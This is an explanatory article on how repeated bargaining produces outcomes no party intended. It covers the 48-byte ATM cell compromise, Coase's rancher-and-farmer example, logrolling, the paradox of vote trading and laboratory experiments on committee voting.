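# Unintended collective outcomes of repeated bargaining

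## What it means for negotiators to produce a result nobody intended

Parties who each know what they want can negotiate repeatedly and end up with a result that none of them was trying to get. Economists, political scientists and sociologists have studied how this happens in legislatures, treaty talks, pay rounds and technical committees, and they disagree about the cause. Repeated bargaining is a series of negotiations in which earlier agreements, or the parties' memories of them, affect later ones.

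### The 48-byte cell

In the 1980s the CCITT, the international committee that set standards for telephone networks, designed Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM) to carry voice, video and computer data over the same lines. ATM divides everything it carries into small blocks of one fixed size, called cells. Each cell has a five-byte header, which gives its destination, and a payload, which holds the content. Delegates from the United States wanted a payload of 64 bytes, and the Europeans wanted 32. According to *Histoire de ATM*, a history by Ritzenthaler, who worked in the industry, the committee fixed the cell at 53 bytes in 1989. That left 48 bytes for the payload, halfway between the two proposals.

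Both sides had good reasons. A digital telephone call produces eight bytes every millisecond, and a cell cannot leave until the caller's voice has filled it, so a 32-byte payload delays the call by 4 milliseconds, 48 bytes by 6 and 64 bytes by 8. Delay matters because telephone lines return an echo of the speaker's voice, and if the echo comes back late enough to annoy people, the operator has to install echo cancellers. In *Re: Packet Sizes*, Dighe (1992) quotes and answers a post by Fred Goldstein, of the computer maker DEC, explaining the French position. With 4 milliseconds added, a call across the length of France could just manage without cancellers, but another 4 milliseconds made them seem necessary. The United States is so large that its operators needed cancellers anyway, so a few more milliseconds made little difference to them, and bigger cells suited computer data because headers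 took up less of the line's capacity. Most of the European delegations came to accept the American view, but France and a few others held out. In *Installed base momentum*, Carpenter (2023) recalls a dinner at which the study group's secretary, Jacques Saint-Blancat of IBM, proudly claimed to have been the first to write down "48", in his meeting notes.

Goldstein concluded that "at 48 octets, EVERYBODY LOSES!" (an octet is a byte). The French got a longer delay than they had fought for, and the Americans got a smaller cell than suited data. Greaves and McAuley were less critical in *Private ATM Networks* (1992). They considered the 6-millisecond delay acceptably low for voice and pointed out that no single cell size would suit every use.

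The harsher view has lasted better among internet engineers. Carpenter cited "from memory" a 1991 report by Ramón Cáceres, based on the sizes of packets then crossing the internet. According to him, it found that a payload of about 50 bytes was the worst possible choice because it left the most cells partly empty. A year later, Carpenter (2024) repeated the claim in *early networking*, but this time thought the paper came from a different laboratory, and could not find it. The claim therefore rests on one engineer's recollection, and later measurements only partly support it.

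In February 1996 Kim Claffy recorded 15 minutes of traffic at FIX West, a point where large networks exchanged packets, and Jerry Scharf counted the packets by size. *Comparing an old flow snapshot with some packet size data* (England, 1996) gives part of the count. About 31% of the packets were 40 bytes long, the length of a packet with no content, which computers send to open a connection or confirm a delivery. Another 22% were 552 bytes. Scharf also used 11.7 million packets from the same month to calculate how much of a line such traffic would waste, and a subscriber who signed as paul (1996) sent the results to a mailing list for network operators. With HDLC, an ordinary way of framing packets, the packets made up 97.7% of the bytes on the line. With ATM they made up 82.6%, or 78.0% when each packet carried a further eight-byte header naming its protocol. CAIDA's *Protocol overhead analysis*,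 which used a much larger sample, gave 80% for ATM and 94% for packets sent over optical lines without it.

Estimates differ on how much of this loss was due to the choice of 48. Some of it came from headers and some from padding, the empty bytes that fill out a packet's last cell. A post signed Kent (1996), which also drew on the FIX West traffic, put ATM's disadvantage at 12%, of which only 2% came from padding. Scharf's byte counts imply a larger loss, with headers taking about 9% of the line, and padding and the eight-byte trailer that ATM attaches to each packet together taking about 8%.

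England's figures also allow a comparison with the sizes the delegates rejected. The nine most common packet lengths made up 71% of the traffic. When those packets are divided into cells, each with a five-byte header, the packets themselves take up the following share of the line.

| Cell payload | Trailer only | Trailer and protocol header |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bytes | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| 48 bytes | 83.8% | 78.3% |
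| 64 bytes | 83.6% | 83.6% |

The middle row is close to Scharf's results for the full sample, which is some reassurance about the missing 29%. With the trailer alone, a 40-byte packet takes up exactly 48 bytes and fills one cell. The protocol header brings it to 56 bytes, so it needs a second cell, which is mostly padding. *Protocol Performance of IP over ATM vs. Ethernet*, a 2002 Intel document, gives 32 bytes as the largest packet that fits in a single cell. For this traffic, then, 48 was narrowly the best of the three sizes without the header and the worst with it. Internet engineers specified that eight-byte header some years after the committee had chosen the cell size.

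In either column, the gap between a 64-byte cell and ordinary framing is much wider than the gap between 64 and 48. Cidon, Derby and colleagues (1990) had found much the same with traffic from university networks in *A Critique of ATM from a Data Communications Perspective*. They saw little difference between the 53-byte cell and an earlier proposal for one of 69 bytes, but found that fixed cells could, in extreme cases, reduce efficiency to nearly half that of variable-length packets. They worked at IBM on a rival design that used variable lengths, so they had an interest in the answer, but the 1996 figures support the same conclusion. The decision to use fixed cells reduced efficiency more than the choice of cell size did, and the delegates had made it before they began to argue about the size.

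### Unintended, unforeseen and unwanted

People who tell the story of the cell as a joke about committees conflate several distinct ideas. An outcome is *unintended* when no party aimed for it, whether or not anyone foresaw it. By this definition, 48 was unintended, because no delegation sought it.

An outcome is *unforeseen* when no party expected it at the time of the deal. The number 48 was not unforeseen, because the delegates knew it when they agreed to it. The awkward fit with 40-byte packets is a better candidate. It resulted from the cell size combined with packet-carrying rules that other engineers wrote later. Greaves and McAuley mention that the eight-byte trailer was still being standardised in 1992. Goldstein saw the problem fairly early, warning in July 1992 about packets that would just overflow a single cell, but the cell size had been final for three years by then.

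An outcome is *unwanted* when there was another available result that every party would have preferred. If the parties could each prefer a different result, every compromise would count as unwanted, since each side can always name something it would have liked better. The 48-byte payload was therefore unwanted only if France and the United States would both have preferred the same alternative. If Goldstein was right that 6 milliseconds was already too long for the French to avoid echo cancellers, then 64 bytes would have served the Americans better and left the French no worse off in that respect. That makes 48 look wasteful, but it does not show that the French would have preferred 64. Greaves and McAuley report a more promising alternative, which is that users of computer networks argued for a larger cell that would travel partly empty when it carried speech. A 64-byte payload with only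 32 bytes of voice in it would have given each side the figure it asked for. But it would also have used 69 bytes of line capacity for every 32 bytes of speech, and whether the French would have preferred that to 48 depends on how much they valued the lost capacity. The cell may still have been unwanted, but the case for saying so is weaker than the joke suggests.

The cell was plainly a compromise everyone saw coming. Two sides named numbers and met in the middle, which takes no special theory to explain. A strike is a harder case because the union and the employer may both foresee it, though neither intends or wants it. They may end up signing terms they could have had at the start without losing a month's pay and output.

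*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), by the sociologist Robert Merton, is the classic statement of the general problem. Merton considered only purposive action, meaning conduct that involves motives and therefore a choice between alternatives. He defined its consequences as the parts of the resulting situation that would not have come about without the action, and called them unanticipated if the actor did not foresee them. Such consequences need not be bad for the actor. Merton traced them to five sources: ignorance, error, an immediate interest so strong that the actor neglects later effects, basic values that require an action regardless of its consequences, and predictions that fail because people respond to them.

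All of this compares results with one actor's expectations. A joint agreement has several parties, and its terms can differ from what any of them wanted at the moment of signing, before it has had any consequences. One party may also foresee a clause's effects and not tell the others, so that the outcome is unanticipated by them but quite possibly intended by that party. Better information would correct ignorance and error, but a delegation that foresees a poor result may still sign because it cannot change the result alone and considers no agreement worse.

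### Terms for what follows

*Bargaining* is negotiation between parties who would all gain from some agreement but disagree about which one, like a buyer and a seller haggling over a used car. The *status quo* is what stays in force if they fail to agree, such as last year's contract in many pay talks. A *veto player* is a party whose consent is needed to change the status quo, such as a landlord who must sign before a tenant may sublet. In a committee that works by consensus, any determined delegation can act as a veto player, as France more or less did.

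A set of choices is an *equilibrium* if no party gains by changing only its own choice. When everyone drives on the right, for example, no driver does better by switching to the left. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no other available outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. A Pareto optimal outcome need not be fair. Splitting a whole cake equally between two children is Pareto optimal, but so is giving all of it to one of them. An equilibrium need not be Pareto optimal. Two countries may each keep a tariff that hurts both of them, because neither gains by dropping its own while the other's remains.

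An *externality* is an effect of a deal on people who are not party to it. For example, when a shop and its supplier agree on deliveries at four in the morning, the noise wakes people who live on the street.

### What repetition adds

In a series of negotiations, one deal can alter the next by changing its starting point. Dighe, who took part in the early work on ATM, recalled it as a succession of battles. The delegates first decided to switch packets rather than circuits, which the telephone network had used. They then fought over whether packets should have a fixed or variable length. Dighe's side proposed packets of 8 to 2,048 bytes, with limits that each network manager could adjust as technology changed. That side lost, largely because most people believed that fixed cells were easier to switch. After that, the delegates had only to choose the cell size, and any single size would suit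 someone badly.

Others then used the number as a starting point. Cidon and colleagues report that a committee of the engineers' association IEEE adopted the same cell while writing a standard for city-wide networks. Greaves and McAuley acknowledged that not everyone thought 48 was the best size but still urged private networks to use it, because only a matching payload would give them the full benefit of mass-produced chips and easy connection to the public network. Political scientists use the term *endogenous status quo* when the parties' own last agreement sets the status quo for their next negotiation.

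Earlier deals also change what the parties expect of each other. Suppose the same delegations had met again to settle some other number. The French would have had reason to think that holding out moves the answer halfway, and the Americans would have had reason to open well above the figure they wanted. The second negotiation could have gone worse than the first even if neither side had become greedier.

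An agreement can also change who makes the later decisions. Within a few years of the CCITT's 1989 agreement on the cell, a largely different set of people was deciding what to do with it. In 1991, companies founded the ATM Forum in California to get products to market quickly. It grew to more than 700 manufacturers and operators and wrote specifications that chose among the options left open by the official standards and filled in missing parts. Many Europeans saw it as an opponent of the official process. France's experimental network followed the official standards rather than the Forum's specifications, while the first commercial networks, in Canada and the United States, used equipment built to the Forum's specifications. Ritzenthaler describes the outcome as a victory of North American pragmatism over a European search for the perfect machine.

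Each of these links can cause a series of sensible deals to end in a result that no party intended, and so can externalities that accumulate because no negotiator has to bear them. Scholars who agree that such results occur still disagree about which link produces them.

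## The view that unplanned results of bargaining are usually good

A long tradition in economics and political thought holds that unintended results are mostly good. Writers in this tradition accept that negotiators are often selfish and short-sighted. They argue that people who pursue their own aims, but need each other's consent, will together take account of more than any one of them could, and so tend to do better than a planner.

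### Order without a designer

The tradition's best-known phrase comes from Adam Ferguson, a philosopher of the Scottish Enlightenment, who wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) that nations stumble on institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". In his example, the man who first claimed a field for himself and his heirs did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law. Ferguson also argued that grand plans for society rarely survive because everyone who would rather scheme for himself opposes anyone who schemes on behalf of others.

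In the twentieth century the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek made the phrase famous and added a reason to expect such orders to work well. The knowledge needed to use resources sensibly is scattered among millions of people, and much of it never reaches a central office in any usable form. Market prices let people act on it anyway. In Hayek's example, if tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without knowing why they should.

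Ferguson claimed less than this. He added that the first man to follow a leader did not see that he was setting an example of permanent subordination, which the greedy would use to take his possessions. He also thought people cling to institutions whose faults they openly admit. His phrase describes how an institution arose, and an institution can arise that way and still be bad. *Spontaneous Order* (Sternberg, 2025), a recent defence of the idea, describes such orders as unplanned, without purpose and self-adjusting. Most of the optimism depends on the self-adjustment. A baker who charges too much loses customers and learns from it, but a delegation that disliked the 48-byte cell could not get a better one elsewhere. The case for markets therefore does not automatically cover negotiated agreements.

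### Coase's cattle

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase considered businesses that harm their neighbours. Most economists at the time wanted to make such a business pay damages, tax it or move it elsewhere. Coase objected that protecting the neighbours harms the business. If a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door, silencing it helps the doctor but hurts the confectioner. Coase argued that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm, which the two parties may be able to do by bargaining.

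In Coase's main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land and eat crops worth $1 a ton. One steer destroys one ton a year, two destroy three tons, and three destroy six. Coase did not say what the cattle earn, so suppose each steer earns the rancher $2.50 a year after his own costs, and his pasture has room for three.

| Steers | Rancher's earnings | Crop loss | Earnings minus loss |
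|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50 | $1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $5.00 | $3 | $2.00 |
| 3 | $7.50 | $6 | $1.50 |

A herd of two steers gives the most valuable mix of beef and crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, a third steer would earn him $2.50 and cost him $3 in compensation, so he stops at two. If the law lets the cattle roam, he would like to keep three. But the farmer would pay up to $3 to remove the third steer, and the rancher would accept anything above $2.50, so they might settle on $2.75. The farmer would pay at most $2 to remove the second steer, which is not enough, so the rancher again keeps two. The law determines who pays whom, which may matter a great deal to both men, but it does not change the number of cattle. Neither man was trying to get the most valuable mix. Economists came to call this result the Coase theorem.

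This view depends on several conditions, two of which Coase stated himself. The law must first settle who is liable, because nobody can buy or sell a right until it is clear who holds it. Dealing must also cost nothing. Coase called this assumption very unrealistic, since people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If a bargain gains the two men only 50 cents a year, an hour of a lawyer's time would cost more than they gain. Bargaining over factory smoke is harder still, because the smoke may affect a vast number of people. Where dealing is expensive, the law's first allocation of rights may remain even if another would be more valuable, so Coase considered whether a single firm or direct government regulation might do better.

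The example also relies on assumptions that he left mostly unstated. These are that everyone the cattle affect takes part in the bargain, that the farmer's willingness to pay does not depend on how rich or poor the law has made him, and that each man knows, or can find out, roughly what the third steer is worth to the other.

Coase admitted that the rancher might keep extra cattle just to extract a larger payment for removing them. He dismissed such manoeuvres as preliminaries that do not affect the final position. That is reasonable for a single bargain, but if the two men renegotiate every year, they may repeat these manoeuvres each time.

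### Votes as a substitute for money

Committee members who care intensely about one issue usually cannot pay others for their votes, but they can support another member's proposal in return for support on their own. This is called vote trading, or logrolling. Buchanan and Tullock (1962) defended some vote trading in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. An ordinary majority vote gives a passionate opponent of a measure no more weight than a supporter who barely cares. If the opponent offers that supporter help on another issue, both can gain. Trading changes the result only where the minority cares more than the majority, and those are the cases where ordinary majority voting works badly.

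Their example is a township of 100 farmers, in which four or five depend on each local road and everyone's taxes pay for repairs. To add figures, suppose there are 20 roads with five farmers on each. A repair costs $100, or $1 per taxpayer, and is worth $30 to each of the five farmers who use the road. Each repair would therefore produce $150 of benefit, but if the township votes on each road separately, every proposal loses by 95 votes to 5. If the farmers trade votes until all 20 roads are repaired, each farmer pays $20 in taxes and gets a repair worth $30.

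Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged that the trading would not stop at repairs. A majority needs only 51 votes, so the farmers on eleven roads can pass any proposal. Suppose a smoother surface costs another $100 per road but is worth only $15 to each of the road's five users, or $75 in all. A farmer in an eleven-road deal still votes for it, because he pays $11 in tax for a benefit worth $15. Other farmers make overlapping deals of their own until every road gets the new surface and everyone pays $20 for something worth $15. The outcome is unwanted in the strict sense, because every farmer would have preferred to stop at the repairs. It closely resembles what later writers called the paradox of vote trading.

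The farmers are still better off than they would have been with separate votes. Each has paid a total of $40 for benefits worth $45, whereas without trading there would have been no repairs. But one more wasteful improvement on the same terms would eliminate that gain, so whether vote trading does more good than harm depends on how many such proposals the farmers can think of.

Buchanan and Tullock did not think the farmers could avoid this simply by foreseeing it and holding back. The first farmer to abandon restraint gains for a while, and restraint would last only if each farmer held back on condition that the others did, and trusted all of them to do the same. Buchanan and Tullock considered that much trust highly improbable and put more hope in changing the voting rules.

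### Lindblom's partisans

The political scientist Charles Lindblom doubted that any person or committee could make all the comparisons that a comprehensive plan would require. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) pointed out that the US federal budget filled 2,000 pages, and the committee hearings on it many thousands more. He argued that, in practice, policy gets much of its coordination from *partisan mutual adjustment*, in which decision-makers with different values adapt to one another without agreeing on goals or even recognising a common problem. They may defer, bargain, make threats, or ignore each other and deal with the consequences later.

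Lindblom illustrated this with a highway programme. The president and some advisers want new roads for defence, for economic development and to relieve congestion. They give no thought to toll-road owners, the homes that will be destroyed or church attendance. When the plan reaches Congress, representatives of the states and the toll roads demand changes. Other groups press their concerns on the officials who carry out the programme. Years later, churchmen notice that people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to bring them back to church. No single participant considers everything, but someone eventually attends to each consequence. The participants do not have to agree about values either. Legislators can all support a sales tax for quite different reasons.

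Lindblom hypothesized that bargaining lets any value that matters to some group influence policy somewhere, and that policy will tend to respond more to values that people hold widely or intensely. He developed the argument at book length in *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965).

The churchmen are a less reassuring example than Lindblom intended, because the roads already exist by the time they act. He thought they didn't need to connect the empty pews with the highway programme, but if they don't, nobody learns anything that would improve the next programme. Late adjustment is acceptable for harms that people can reverse, but much less so for a demolished neighbourhood. His claim about weighting is also conditional. He argued that even a small minority of active citizens could produce a satisfactory balance if their concerns roughly matched those of everyone else who cared, but the concerns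 of organised groups may not match. He also acknowledged that a group can turn the need for its consent into blackmail, and suggested that this had perhaps happened in the fight against desegregation. He called for research comparing mutual adjustment with central coordination to find out when each works better.

### How patience can sustain cooperation

Buchanan and Tullock doubted that restraint could last, but the theory of repeated games gives conditions under which it can. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, which fits the tariff example well. Suppose two countries each earn 3 points a year if both keep tariffs low, and 1 point if both keep them high. If only one has a high tariff, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. If they choose only once, each country earns more with a high tariff whatever the other does, so both choose high tariffs and earn 1 point each.

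Now suppose the two countries choose their tariffs every year, with no known end. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be what a point next year is worth today. This value is lower if governments are impatient or if the relationship may break down. Each country keeps its tariff low until the other raises its own, then keeps its tariff high forever.

A country that always cooperates gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). One that raises its tariff now gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which equals 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well if

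3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. In general, if T is the payoff from cheating alone, R the payoff from mutual cooperation and P the payoff when both refuse, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

A larger temptation to cheat raises the patience required, and a worse breakdown lowers it.

The threat is credible because high tariffs on both sides are an equilibrium. For the same reason, patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, and two very patient countries can stay stuck with high tariffs indefinitely. Cooperation also requires that each side can see what the other did and that neither knows which round will be the last. If they knew, both would raise tariffs in that round. They would then have no future cooperation to lose by raising tariffs in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies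 to every earlier round.

In *Repeated Majority Voting* (2024), Macé and Treibich applied this reasoning to committees. They found that repeated voting can be much more efficient than a single vote because members sometimes vote against their immediate preference to serve the group's long-term interest. An earlier version, *A Model of Repeated Collective Decisions* (2023), includes an example with three members and two kinds of proposal.

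| Proposal | First member | Second member | Third member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| B | +5 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Both kinds are worth passing, and each member is equally likely to be in any of the three positions. If the committee votes only once, neither kind passes under unanimity, and only A passes under majority rule.

Suppose instead that the committee meets indefinitely and that a single failure to pass a proposal would end all cooperation. Under unanimity, the member who stands to lose 3 from A can still accept it, because every later meeting brings an expected gain of 1. If δ is at least 3/4, those future gains are worth at least 3 today, and every proposal passes. Under majority rule A passes anyway, so a member only has to be willing to accept a loss of 1 on B. But members would also lose less from a breakdown, since A would go on passing afterwards.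 The condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(2 − p), where p is the share of proposals that are of kind A. If p is 0.8, δ must be at least about 0.83, so members must be more patient under majority rule than under unanimity.

Nobody in this committee promises anyone a particular vote. Members go along with a proposal that hurts them because they value a committee in which others do the same. In the general model, if members are patient enough, the committee can unanimously adopt every proposal whose total benefits exceed its total harms and reject all the others. Macé and Treibich suggest that this helps explain why so many committees decide by consensus when their rules allow majority decisions.

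This is probably the best formal support for the optimistic view of repeated bargaining, but it relies on strong assumptions. Members have the same prospects before each proposal arrives, so there is no permanent minority. Everyone can see what each proposal is worth to everyone else. Each proposal is also new and independent of earlier ones, so the model leaves out an endogenous status quo. Even under these assumptions, efficient cooperation is only the best of many equilibria. In others, the committee does worse than if everyone voted in their own immediate interest, because members punish each other for supporting good proposals. Macé and Treibich show that some cooperation can survive without such punishments, but the range of achievable outcomes may be narrower.

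### What private information costs

The rancher and the farmer could strike their bargain because each had some idea of what the third steer was worth to the other. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied bargaining without that knowledge in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). They considered a seller with one object and a single possible buyer, each of whom knows only their own valuation and can refuse to take part. If the ranges of possible valuations overlap, no bargaining procedure can ensure, without money from an outsider, that the two trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

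The buyer gains by pretending to want the object less, and the seller by pretending to want it more. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both have reason to be honest if the buyer pays the seller's stated cost and the seller receives the buyer's stated value, because neither person's statement then affects their own price. But if the value is 0.6 and the cost is 0.4, the buyer pays 0.4, the seller receives 0.6, and somebody has to supply the missing 0.2. The average shortfall is 1/6, which equals the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that every efficient procedure needs at least this large a subsidy on average if the parties are free to refuse.

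Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure leads to a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. A simple game achieves this. Both sides name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In an equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson had already found, the seller asks for two-thirds of the cost plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two-thirds of the value plus 1/12. With a cost of 0.4 and a value of 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though a trade would produce a total gain of 0.2.

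To find the total loss, let d be the amount by which value exceeds cost. Its probability density is 1 − d when d is positive, so the possible gain from trade is the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The best procedure captures only the part from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84% of the possible gain. About 44% of worthwhile trades do not happen, but only about 16% of the possible gain is lost because those trades have the least to gain.

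Private information can prevent a deal when the gain is as small as the 50 cents that the rancher and the farmer could share. In *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, McKelvey and Page (2000) extended the result to Coase's theorem. They found that, under fairly standard assumptions about preferences and with evenly spread private information, even the most efficient procedure is biased towards the status quo. If the rancher starts with the right to let the cattle roam, the herd will tend to stay too large. The law then affects the size of the herd even if meeting, negotiating and drafting the contract are free.

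Defenders of bargaining can answer that capturing 84% of the possible gain is quite good. Even a fixed price of 1/2, which each side can only take or leave, would capture 1/8, or three-quarters of the possible gain. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that the loss is never more than half if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, though half is still a lot to lose. Defenders can also cite *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, in which Gresik and Satterthwaite found that the inefficiency of the best procedures falls as the number of traders rises, but that is little help to two governments negotiating a treaty.

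Another reply is that an extra dollar may not be worth the same to people however rich they are and whatever risks they face, as the model assumes. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, showed that two parties can trade efficiently despite private information if risk aversion or the effects of wealth are strong enough, and argued that realistic levels suffice. This supports Coase's claim that bargaining is efficient but weakens his claim that the law affects only who pays, not the outcome. If wealth affects what people will pay, the law can change the outcome by making one side richer.

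The most persuasive defence is that a planner does not know the valuations either. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof covers every procedure that the parties may refuse, including one designed by a well-meaning mediator, so it does not support replacing free negotiation with another voluntary scheme. It does leave room for compulsion. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already shown that efficient results are possible without a subsidy if some people have to take part even when they expect to lose. Lindblom wanted the kind of comparison this calls for, which is whether a real authority would use that power well enough to beat a bargain that captures 84% of the gains. The 84% counts only what the buyer and the seller gain, so it leaves out any harm their trade does to other people.

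## The view that deals between some parties harm the rest

A bargain can benefit both people who make it and harm everyone else. In a committee that meets repeatedly, each member gains from their own deals and loses from deals made by others. The political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams showed that the losses can outweigh the gains for every member at once.

Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, responded to the optimism about vote trading that Buchanan and Tullock had encouraged. They agreed that a trade makes the two traders better off, and thought that occasional trading probably does more good than harm. But a trade can impose an externality on the other members, and when everybody trades, everybody may end up worse off. They wanted partly to explain failures like the one E. E. Schattschneider described in a 1935 book on tariffs. By his account, the people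 writing the tariff meant to protect a few deserving industries, but protected so many that the policy stopped making sense.

### Six motions and three trades

Suppose Alice, Ben and Clara sit on a committee that decides by majority vote. Each sponsors two motions, one with each colleague as a possible trading partner. If a motion passes, its sponsor gains 3 points, the partner loses 1 and the remaining member loses 3.

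| Motion | Sponsor | Partner | Alice | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Ben | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | Ben | Alice | −1 | +3 | −3 |
| 3 | Ben | Clara | −3 | +3 | −1 |
| 4 | Clara | Ben | −3 | −1 | +3 |
| 5 | Clara | Alice | −1 | −3 | +3 |
| 6 | Alice | Clara | +3 | −3 | −1 |
| All six | | | −2 | −2 | −2 |

If they all vote sincerely, every motion loses by two votes to one and everyone gets 0. But Alice and Ben can agree to vote for each other's motions, 1 and 2. Alice then gains 3 points from her own motion and loses 1 from Ben's, so she ends up 2 points ahead, as does Ben. Clara loses 3 points on each motion. The other two pairs can make the same kind of deal.

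| Trades made | Alice | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice with Ben | +2 | +2 | −6 |
| Also Ben with Clara | −4 | +4 | −4 |
| Also Clara with Alice | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Each trade raises both traders' totals by 2 when they make it. By the end, all six motions have passed, but all three members would have preferred that none had.

Clara can't avoid this by refusing to trade, even if she foresees it. Alice and Ben would still trade with each other, and she would finish with −6. If she trades with one of them she finishes with −4, and if she trades with both, −2. Each trade she makes adds 2 points to her total whatever the others do. The harm to her comes from the trade between the other two, which she can't stop. Everyone trading is therefore a bad equilibrium. Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, notes that Riker and Brams had also concluded that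 a member does worst by refusing to trade while the others go ahead.

To see how much depends on the numbers, let a motion give its sponsor g, cost the partner p and cost the third member t. Two members gain from trading if g is greater than p. If all three pairs trade, each member is the sponsor of two motions, the partner on two and the outsider on two, and finishes with 2(g − p − t). Everyone therefore trades and everyone loses when

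p < g < p + t.

In the example, 3 lies between 1 and 4. If the outsider lost only 1 point from each motion, the same three trades would leave everyone with +2, and the optimists would be right about this committee. Both sides can accept this arithmetic but disagree about how much real deals harm outsiders.

Casella and Macé (2021) survey the research that followed in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* and work through Riker and Brams's own example. The motions initially have majority support and would together give each member 2 points. Each pair of members then trades votes to defeat two motions, one that each trader strongly dislikes. After all three pairs have traded, every motion fails and everyone has 0. As before, each trade gains the traders 2 points apiece and costs the outsider 6. Vote trading can defeat good measures just as easily as it can pass the wasteful ones people usually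 blame it for.

### Keeping promises

The trades work only if members keep their word. If the committee meets only once and everyone votes at the same time, each pair of traders faces the same prisoner's dilemma as the two countries with tariffs. Either trader would get 3 points instead of 2 by breaking a promise that the other kept. Because the members can't trust each other, all three vote sincerely and get 0, which is 2 points more than each would get if they all kept their promises.

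Repeated meetings can remove that protection. Suppose six new motions of the same kind come up every year, and let δ again be what a point next year is worth today. A member who breaks a promise saves 1 point now but loses the partnership, which would have been worth 2 points in every later year. The member does at least as well by keeping the promise if 1 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ), that is, if δ is at least 1/3.

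The members could use the same kind of threat to sustain a pact not to trade. They would agree that after any breach, all three pairs will trade every year. Two members who break the pact would each gain 2 points now and lose 2 points in every later year. The pact therefore holds if 2 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ), which means δ must be at least 1/2. Members that patient could sustain either the pact or the deals they make in pairs. If δ is 0.4, they are patient enough to honour the deals but not the pact, even though the deals leave them all worse off.

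### Face-to-face bargaining in the laboratory

In *Vote trading*, McKelvey and Ordeshook (1980) ran the first experimental test, with ninety bargaining experiments on groups of three or five people. In the eighteen experiments with binding commitments, nine groups first traded their way to an outcome that was not Pareto optimal, and five of those nine later replaced it with one that was. McKelvey and Ordeshook found little support for the paradox when commitments were not binding. In one three-person game of this kind, six of seven groups reached outcomes the researchers called equitable.

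This fits the reasoning about promises, but it does not show whether talking helps, because the comparison was between binding and non-binding commitments, and McKelvey and Ordeshook had people negotiate face to face. At most, it shows that free discussion does not always prevent the paradox when deals are binding.

Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, cite the experiment as evidence that Riker and Brams's examples are more than theoretical curiosities. That seems right, although half of the groups with binding commitments avoided the trap and most of the others got out of it. Eighteen trials are also very few. In the same project, the 1980 experiments strongly supported a particular theory of which coalitions would form, but McKelvey and Ordeshook (1983), in *Some experimental results that fail to support the competitive solution*,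 could not reproduce that support in further tests.

A companion paper, *Some Experimental Ambiguities with Respect to the Core for Majority Rule Voting* (McKelvey and Ordeshook, 1979), shows in more detail how groups went wrong. In its games, five people had to pass or reject five bills, which they could discuss freely and in any order. Once a majority signed a card recording its decision on some of the bills, that decision was final. Each game had one combination of results that a majority preferred to any other, called the *Condorcet winner*. In the original version, this was to pass bills C and E and reject the rest.

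Bill A gave the first player 10 points and took 2 from the second, while bill B did the reverse. By supporting both bills, these two players could gain 8 points each, while the other three would lose 4, 4 and 10. McKelvey and Ordeshook suspected that this trade drew groups away from the Condorcet winner, so they tried versions in which B took 12 points from the first player. The groups then reached the Condorcet winner in 6 of 14 trials, compared with 4 of 14 in the original game. Over all 42 trials, they reached it 19 times.

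A different change had a much larger effect. McKelvey and Ordeshook wrote out 26 of the 32 possible combinations, gave each a letter and told the groups to choose one letter by majority vote. All seven groups chose the Condorcet winner. Deciding bill by bill had apparently led people to look for trades between pairs instead of comparing complete results. But seven trials are not many, and in another game that offered a list of complete outcomes, only 18 of 30 groups found the Condorcet winner.

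### Where trading stops

Riker and Brams left open whether trading would ever end, since each deal changes what the next pair can gain. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, answered this by treating votes as physical ballots, each marked with one motion. Members may exchange any number of ballots, in groups of any size, but a group trades only if all its members would gain if the vote were held immediately afterwards. An allocation of ballots is *stable* if no group can make such a trade.

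Casella and Palfrey proved that some sequence of trades always leads to a stable allocation. This holds for any number of motions and any odd number of voters, as long as nobody's view of one motion depends on what happens to another. If every available trade has some chance of happening, the committee will eventually reach a stable allocation.

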